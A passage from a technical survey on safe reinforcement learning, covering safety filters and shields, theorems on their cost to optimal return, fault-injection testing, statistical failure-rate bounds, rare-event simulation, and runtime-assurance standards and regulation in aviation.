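The learned switches lack an advantage of the Simplex architecture, whose decision module is simple enough to verify. Each is a neural network with 530,000 to 2.1 million parameters, and a flipped bit in it could disable the protection. Lazarus and colleagues used a linear rule because they considered deep networks too hard to verify.

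Some requirements have no best policy. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that moves from its starting state either to a goal or to a state with a reward of 1, and then goes back to the start. It must visit the goal at least once. With γ = 0.995, visiting the goal first loses 0.995 in discounted reward, but visiting it after 100 visits to the rewarding state loses only 0.37. Delaying the visit further always loses less, but never visiting the goal breaks the requirement. A theorem can therefore guarantee only a return within some ε of the limit.

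### Learning behind a perfect filter

The three-state example fails because the recoverable set depends on the choice of fallback controller. Oh and colleagues instead use the largest safe set, which does not depend on that choice. In the example, this set contains both *q*₀ and *q*₁, so the policy may keep control.

A safety-critical MDP is an ordinary MDP with failure states that the machine must never enter. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the largest safe set. A filter is perfect if it always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

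The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the machine. When the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter outputs φ(*s*, *a*), and this action determines the reward and the next state. The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safety:** the machine stays in the largest safe set during and after training, whatever the policy proposes.
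2. **Convergence:** an algorithm that converges on MDPs with fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. **Optimality:** if the policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best, the policy and filter together earn within ε of the best return of any safe policy on the original machine.

Safety follows by the same induction as for recoverable sets, and convergence for the same reason as with a fixed shield. For optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the equations that define the best return *V*(*s*) with and without the filter:

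$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\varphi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}
=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}.$$

The policy on the left may propose any action, but the filter turns its proposals into safe actions and leaves every safe action available. Both sides therefore take the maximum over the same set of safe actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal.

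Suppose braking gives a return of 1, coasting 3 and accelerating 5, but accelerating is unsafe. With the filter in place, proposing each action in turn gives returns of 1, 3 and 3 if the filter replaces accelerating with coasting, or 1, 3 and 1 if it replaces accelerating with braking. The best return is 3 whichever safe action the filter substitutes. An over-cautious filter that also blocks coasting reduces the best return to 1.

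The same proof works for a filter based on a smaller invariant set, but then the benchmark is only the best return among policies that stay in that set. The theorem does not bound how far that return falls below the best safe return.

This approach credits the reward to the action the policy proposed, although *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action carried out. Crediting the proposal doesn't mislead the policy when the filter is fixed, because the same proposal in the same state always leads to the same action. Removing the filter can change which action follows a proposal, so the guarantee requires the same filter in training and in operation.

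### Tests of the filtered-learning theorem

Oh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated problems for safe reinforcement learning. In the first, a small car with 72 sensor readings drives to a goal among pillars. In the second, the car has 40 readings and circles quickly inside a square wall. Both tasks have far too many readings for a grid, so the team trained a neural network to estimate the safety value, and also trained a fallback policy to avoid failure.

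They built two filters from these parts. The value filter accepts an action if the network rates it as safe enough. The rollout filter simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car nearly stops without a failure. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so the rollout filter is valid even if the networks are inaccurate.

Across five training runs per task, the car never failed with the rollout filter. It sometimes failed with the value filter, but less often than with two standard methods that used no filter. Returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. In the circling task, the rollout filter made learning much faster, probably because the fastest circles lie close to the wall and unfiltered cars kept hitting it.

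The failure count covers only the training of the task policy, which lasted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in simulation. The rollout filter also needs an accurate simulator. Neither filter is known to use the largest safe set, so the high returns are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In its simplest problem, a point moves along a line and earns the most reward at position 2, but any position beyond 1 is unsafe. The largest safe set and the best controller are known exactly. The best controller had a return of −219.37, and a policy trained with an exact filter reached −219.40 without a violation.

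### Why learning can miss the optimum

Even with a perfect filter, the learning algorithm still has to find the best policy. The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite include one for Q-learning with a table of values. Such proofs do not apply to the deep networks that engineers train.

Filtering can make the search for a good policy harder. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call one cause action aliasing. Suppose the filter limits a car's acceleration to 2 metres per second squared. Proposals of 3 and 9 both become 2 and get the same reward. If the best acceleration is −1 and the policy currently proposes 9, a slightly smaller proposal doesn't change the reward, so the algorithm has no sign that it should go lower.

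The effect depends on where the filter is placed. If it is part of the environment, the network that estimates returns can partly smooth over the flat region. If it is the last layer of the policy, the training signal in that direction is exactly zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this arrangement could match or outperform the other.

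A common correction is to penalize the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes its action. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't have to lower the best return, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions itself and avoid the penalty.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) had already found that replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one generally disrupts Q-learning, and they proposed an alternative. For methods that adjust the policy directly, they derived corrections that remove the bias from the training signal. Oh and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the belief that filters limit performance. The two results are compatible because Gros and colleagues studied the learning process, while the theorem concerns the best policy that learning could reach.

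### Filters that are not perfect

Most real filters are approximate. *FAITH* applies the theorem of Oh and colleagues to a neural-network filter, but states that the guarantee does not cover the resulting controller. *FAITH* tests this controller on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep out of areas where people might stand, and does not count falling over as unsafe.

With the filter, all but two of 4,096 walking runs (99.95 percent) were safe, compared with 80 percent without it. The filtered robot kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return, while a simpler barrier filter with the same safety rate kept 90 percent. When a push started each run, 85 percent of runs were safe with the filter and 22 percent without it, but the filter reduced the return by 35 percent. The robot often gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area.

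Zhang and colleagues also trained the task policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards. In a task where a car drives in circles, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. This supports Miller and colleagues' condition that the shield must be present during training.

A different theorem accepts that the filter changes the policy and bounds the loss. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) assumes that the filter changes the policy's action probabilities by at most δ in every state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If *J* is the expected return and *A* is the largest amount by which a single action can change it, then

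$$J_{\text{filtered}}\ge J_{\text{policy}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

This bound is often too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If *A* = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound permits a loss of 1,400. δ would have to be about 0.0000005 to lower the bound to 10.

δ is infinite for many filters. If a policy chooses from a continuous range of accelerations, each exact value has probability zero. A filter that lowers every excessive command to exactly 2 gives that value a positive probability, which makes the divergence infinite.

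*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses a learned estimate of future intervention costs to choose among safe actions. The safety proof doesn't depend on this estimate, so a poor estimate can't make the machine unsafe if a safe action is always available. The paper also bounds the total cost of interventions, but not the loss of return. The bound depends on how far the filter has to relax its performance condition during the run, which may grow with the length of the run.

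### Keeping the fallback's guarantee

Other theorems promise less about performance but require less knowledge of the machine. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, assume a fallback controller that brings the machine to a goal region from every state with probability at least 1 − ε. Their wrapper needs no model of the machine. It uses the critic, the network that estimated returns during training, and works as follows:

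1. The wrapper records the best critic value so far.
2. If the current state's value exceeds that record by at least a fixed amount ν, the policy acts and the record rises.
3. Otherwise, the policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback controller acts the rest of the time.

The critic's values have an upper limit, so the record can rise only a finite number of times. If it starts at −50, cannot exceed 0 and rises by at least 0.01 each time, it can rise at most 5,000 times. The random permissions also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After some point only the fallback controller acts, so the whole system reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε.

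The proof works because the wrapper eventually stops using the policy. A machine that runs indefinitely therefore gets the fallback controller's long-run average reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine avoids unsafe states on the way to the goal. Bolychev and colleagues say in their abstract that the wrapper preserves or improves the policy's performance, but they support this claim with experiments, and none of their theorems is about return.

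Those experiments used a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. The most permissive setting started with a 95 percent chance of letting the policy act and multiplied that chance by 0.9999 at each step, so it was still 86 percent after 1,000 steps, the length of the longest test. This setting earned about as much reward as the policy alone, but it often missed the goal with partly trained policies. The strictest setting reached the goal in every run but earned less reward than the permissive settings once the policy was better trained. The same wrapper can provide the guarantee or the policy's full performance, depending on the setting and the length of the run.

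### Bounds relative to a baseline

Safe policy improvement compares a new policy with the one already in use. A typical guarantee is that, with 95 percent probability, the new policy's expected return is at least the old one's minus a small margin. "Safe" here refers to the return, so a delivery robot that learns to take corners more tightly may satisfy the guarantee while colliding more often, unless the reward accounts for collisions.

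*LexiSafe* (2026) adds a separate bound on safety for policies trained only on recorded data. With enough data, the expected safety cost is at most a chosen limit κ plus ε, and the return is within ε of the best. The safety bound applies to the policy after a first stage of training for safety, and the performance bound applies to the policy after a second stage of training for return. The two bounds form a joint guarantee only if the second stage preserves the safety achieved in the first. Both bounds also depend on how well the recordings cover the situations the new policy will meet, so neither is guaranteed to hold after a motor fault that never occurred in the recordings.

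Theories of control with untrusted advice treat the learned policy's output as advice that may be wrong. They give one upper bound on the controller's total penalty when the advice is good and another when it is bad. Suppose a drone's camera has failed and may recover by itself. Hovering adds 1 penalty point per minute, and landing so that someone can collect the drone adds 10. Without advice, the drone can hover for 10 minutes and then land if the camera has not recovered. Its total penalty is then never more than twice that of the best choice in hindsight.

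Now suppose a learned model predicts whether the failure will last more than 10 minutes. The drone lands after 5 minutes if the model predicts a long failure and waits up to 20 minutes if it predicts a short one.

| Prediction | Actual failure | Cost | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Over 10 minutes | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Long | Just over 5 minutes | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Short | 8 minutes | 8 | 8 | 1 |
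| Short | Over 20 minutes | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The cost is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost when the prediction is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. Trusting the prediction more would lower the first number and raise the second. Unlike most results about learned policies, this bound limits the cost of a bad prediction without assuming how often predictions are bad. It covers only cost, so a separate proof must show that hovering and landing are both safe.

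A designer can also model shielding as a quantitative game, with a penalty for each override and for poor performance at each step, measured for example by the number of cars waiting at a traffic light. A program then finds the shield with the lowest long-run average penalty against the worst possible policy and traffic. If a bad signal would add 6 points to the penalty for waiting, the shield overrides the policy when an override adds 4 points, but not when it adds 10.

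A designer can build a shield by first removing every losing state from a safety game. In a finite model, the shield guarantees both safety and an upper limit on the machine's average cost. But the limit is for the worst case and may be far above the cost in normal traffic.

### How wide the gap is

Miller and colleagues classify six approaches by what they guarantee:

| Approach | Safe | Optimal | Works without a model |
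|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing, based on reachable sets | No | No | No |
| Black-Box Simplex | Under an extra condition | No | No |
| SOTER, a framework for programming robots | Yes | No | No |
| Filters based on barrier functions | Yes | No | No |
| Shielding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their learned switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes their theorem, since the trained switches were not always optimal.

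Oh and colleagues nevertheless write that they prove "for the first time" that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce performance in the long run. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proved a very similar theorem. It states that if an algorithm converges to the best policy in an environment, adding a safety monitor makes it converge to the best safe policy. The proof matches every policy in the monitored environment with a safe policy in the original one that earns the same reward.

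Oh and colleagues reply that this work and the paper by Markgraf and colleagues do not identify the largest safe set. If a monitor blocks some safe actions, the best policy it permits may earn less reward than the best safe policy. This objection is correct, but getting from the earlier results to the newer theorem takes only a short step, using a monitor that permits every safe action. For a finite model, solving a safety game produces such a monitor, so Miller and colleagues had good reason to credit shielding with both properties. Oh and colleagues add a general statement that includes continuous states and nearly optimal policies.

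In theory, then, the gap is small for a machine with a known model, fixed dynamics and accurate sensors, but much wider when the model has to be learned. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines zero constraint violation with a high-probability bound on lost return. The bound's main term grows with the number of states to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of learning rounds. With ten times as many states, the same accuracy therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds.

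Su and colleagues claim a gap only for real-time systems, where the claim is easier to defend. None of the theorems above covers late commands. In principle, the theorem of Oh and colleagues could cover a fixed delay if the state included the actions still waiting to take effect. With five possible actions and a delay of three steps, the model would have 125 times as many states. This does not work for delays with no upper limit, because the list of waiting actions could grow without end.

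A designer can include faults in the same way, by adding the machine's health to the state. But the largest safe set, like the winning region of a safety game, does not depend on how likely each fault is. If a car's brakes can fail completely at any step, however rarely, the car is safe only if it stays parked, so the theorem guarantees only a return of zero.

Accepting a small risk would let the car drive, but the proof would no longer apply, because it requires a fixed set of safe actions in each state. Heck and colleagues showed with their two-room example that no such set exists under a limit on total risk. The separation between safety and performance therefore depends on allowing no risk.

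## Testing and certification where proof is missing

The joint guarantees proved so far do not cover a machine that must accept some risk or whose model is only approximate. Engineers who still want to use such a machine prove what they can about its protective components, test the whole machine, and write an argument that this evidence is enough. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) gives an iterative method for building such arguments and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. The tests must cover the whole machine because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a good benchmark score for a learned model does not show that the system around it behaves correctly.

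### A fault-injection campaign

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose and recording how the machine responds. Suppose a team is testing a delivery drone that has a learned policy, a monitor and a fallback controller that lands the drone.

1. The team lists the faults, such as a motor that loses half its thrust, a frozen tilt sensor, commands that arrive 0.3 seconds late, and corrupted weights in the policy. The list also includes faults in the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller.
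2. It decides when each fault starts. Random times show typical behaviour, while the last seconds before landing are a harder test.
3. It simulates every case twice with the same starting position and wind, once with the protection and once without.
4. It records safety violations, interventions, recovery time and return.

Comparing the two runs shows what the protection achieved:

| Without protection | With protection | Meaning |
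|---|---|---|
| Violation | Intervention, no violation | The protection prevented a failure |
| Violation | Violation | The protection missed the fault, acted too late or could not help |
| No violation | Intervention, no violation | The intervention was needless |
| No violation | Intervention, violation | The protection caused the failure |

The protected run alone can't show that an intervention was needless, because the intervention changes everything that follows.

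Pairing also makes the loss of return easier to measure, since much of the wind's effect cancels out. If the difference in return has an average of *D* and a standard deviation of *s* over *n* pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about

$$D\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With *s* = 10 points, 400 pairs determine the average loss to within about 1 point. This average is for the tested mix of cases, so if half the test runs contain a fault, the team has to reweight the results by how often faults occur in service.

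Physical machines are usually tested less, because an unprotected run may wreck them. Nesti and colleagues tested a rover that a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers along a corridor. As an obstacle gets closer, the protection limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover until a person lets it continue. The rover avoided a collision when the team commanded it towards an obstacle at almost 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. The team also doubled the policy's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved and the protection slowed it in the bends, but it finished the course. These runs show that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues report no failure rate.

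### How many runs a claim needs

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Twenty flights without a failure, as in the quadrotor test by Berrueta and colleagues, give an exact upper bound of 14 percent. A hundred give 3 percent, so the policies of Corsi and colleagues could pass 100 trials and still have collision rates of up to 0.62 percent.

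Showing that a drone fails at most once in a million flights takes about three million flights without a failure. If each flight lasts an hour, one drone would have to fly nonstop for 342 years, or 100 drones for more than three. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million flights. The drone must also be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A drone that fails once in a million flights has a 5 percent chance of completing three million without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74 percent chance. Retraining the policy creates a different system, so testing has to start again.

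The runs must also be independent. If 3,000 simulated flights use only 30 wind patterns, and the wind largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to that from 30 flights than from 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

Fault injection reduces the number of runs because the team doesn't have to wait for faults to occur. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability of condition *f* in a flight, where "no fault" counts as one of the conditions, and let *b*(*f*) be an upper bound on the probability of failure under that condition. Then

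$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\sum_f P(f)\,b(f)+P(\text{unlisted fault}).$$

If a motor fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 flights and the controller handles 300 injected motor faults without a failure, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence that motor faults cause at most one failure per million flights. With ten kinds of fault, the team needs about 530 runs of each, instead of 300, for all ten bounds to hold together at the same confidence.

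This calculation has two gaps. The first is the bound for healthy flights, which must itself be near one in a million because almost every flight is free of faults. Establishing that bound by testing alone would again take millions of runs, but a safety proof for the healthy machine could fill this gap. The second is the last term, which covers faults missing from the list. If such faults occur once in 100,000 flights, they could add ten failures per million flights, however well the controller handles the listed faults.

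Simulated runs support an even weaker claim, because the bound applies only to the simulator. Jäger and colleagues completed 4,000 simulated runs without a violation, which gives a bound of 0.075 percent on the violation rate, but their physical robot broke its limit in 8 of 12 interventions with the same settings.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more frequent in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Each failed run counts with a weight, its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

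$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{failed}}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a drone crashes exactly when a motor fault, which occurs in 1 of 10,000 flights, coincides with a strong gust, which occurs in 1 of 100. The true crash probability is one in a million. In the test, the fault and the gust each occur in half the runs, so about 250 of 1,000 runs crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.0001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.000004, and the estimate is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 5 percent of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 300 million runs for the same precision.

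Another method, splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose 1 in 10 flights comes within 5 metres of a building, 1 in 10 of those comes within 4 metres, and so on until the sixth stage, a collision. Whenever a simulated flight reaches a stage, the program saves its state and starts new runs from there with fresh random wind. With 1,000 runs per stage, the program can estimate the one-in-a-million probability of a collision from 6,000 runs. The method requires a measure of how close the drone is to failing and a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

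Neither method corrects a wrong assumption about the world. If motor faults are five times as common as assumed, the crashes in the example are too. If frozen sensors also cause a crash in 1 of every 100,000 flights but the test never includes them, the estimate stays at one per million, with the same small standard error, while the true rate is 11 per million.

### Runtime assurance in aviation standards

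Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which developers collect evidence for each hardware and software component before it flies. This works poorly for a learned policy, because nobody wrote its behaviour down as requirements that an inspector could check one by one.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organization ASTM, describes runtime assurance as an alternative or a supplement. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. The architecture is similar to Simplex, and a learned policy is one example of what F3269 calls a complex function.

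| Component | Task | Must be assured |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Normally controls the aircraft | No |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and fallback controller use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller acts | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one controller | Yes |
| Fallback controller | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Yes |

"Assured" means that there is enough evidence that development was sufficiently rigorous. That evidence need not be a mathematical proof, and the rigor required depends on how much harm a failure of the policy could do. In the basic Simplex design, one faulty sensor can give both controllers wrong data. The input manager addresses this weakness by rejecting impossible values and checking whether independent measurements are consistent, though a plausible wrong reading may still get through.

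The designer must also calculate where the protection works. If *D*(*R*ᵢ) is the set of conditions in which fallback controller *i* is assured to keep the aircraft safe, and *D*(*M*ⱼ) the set in which monitor *j* is assured to detect trouble, the coverage is

$$D=\Big(\bigcup_i D(R_i)\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D(M_j)\Big).$$

For instance, if the fallback controller can land a drone in winds of up to 12 metres per second and the monitor needs satellite navigation, the coverage excludes stronger winds and lost navigation signals. The designer must keep the system within this coverage. Finding *D*(*R*ᵢ) is the familiar problem of finding a recoverable set, so under F3269 the designer still needs evidence, but about the fallback controller instead of the policy.

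*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) claims that with runtime assurance, the learned component may still contain surprises, but they have no effect on safety. This lets an engineer replace the policy after certification with few changes to the approval. But the policy's quality still matters if the fallback controller is imperfect. Suppose the fallback fails in 1 of 1,000 uses. If a new policy raises interventions from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 10, failures rise from 1 to 100 per million flights. ASTM therefore advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed policy.

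F3269 is stricter about safety than about performance. It requires keeping the aircraft within its limits and accounting for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of frequent switching. The monitor must be able to return control to the policy, but the practice sets no minimum for how often it does so, so a drone that lands needlessly on many flights could still comply.

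### What regulators had settled by December 2026

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active. The rules for machine learning itself are less settled, especially for reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

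EASA's guidance goes further than its proposed rules. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. For a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed questions to put to applicants, including whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

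The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise requires evidence that AI is safe before aviation uses it, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* explains that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt and may become less safe than it was originally. A policy that retrains during operation, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, is "learning" AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

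A joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to fill part of this gap. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a separate analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* concluded in 2024 that the existing rules offer no adequate accepted way to show compliance. Because the standard is still a draft, that conclusion still largely applies.

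### Protection in service and needless interventions

The best-established example in F3269 is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. It monitors the aircraft and leaves the pilot in control until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre, and the pilot regains control once the aircraft's path clears nearby terrain. Engineers have also adapted the system to light aircraft and drones.

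In this design the pilot fills the role of the learned policy. ASTM classes the pilot as an unassured function because a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The F-16 system is good evidence that a trusted recovery controller can protect an aircraft from an untrusted one in service. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because a pilot seldom flies at the ground by mistake, while a policy that earns more return near its limits may reach them on every flight.

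The timing of the recovery matters for performance as well as safety. The system is meant to support low flying and make it safer, but a recovery that triggers too early would interrupt those flights.

Lazarus and colleagues measured this trade-off for drones in simulation. They made the wind strong enough that an unprotected six-rotor drone left its permitted region in about a quarter of flights, then tested two kinds of parachute switch in the same winds. One opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the region's edge, and the other was a trained rule that also used speed and wind. The trained rule kept more flights inside the region for the same number of parachute openings. Since only about a quarter of flights needed a parachute, a switch that opened it in 40 percent would have ended at least 15 percent of flights needlessly. Because the team chose the wind to push drones out of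 the region, the results don't show how often either switch would intervene needlessly in ordinary weather.

Nesti and colleagues accepted less protection at the rover's sides to avoid needless stops. Their corridor was about two metres wide, and side zones as cautious as the front ones would have stopped the rover often. They made the side zones smaller, arguing that the policy's top speed of 1 metre per second left enough room to stop. That argument depends on the untrusted policy keeping to that speed, and the simulated attack doubled it.

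In service, nobody can repeat a flight with the protection switched off to see whether an intervention was necessary. One solution is to run the monitor without authority to intervene, under a safety pilot's supervision, and count the alarms on flights that would have ended safely anyway. Such alarms are common enough to measure. If 20 of 1,000 flights have one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. If none of those flights crashes, we can conclude only that the crash rate is below 0.3 percent.
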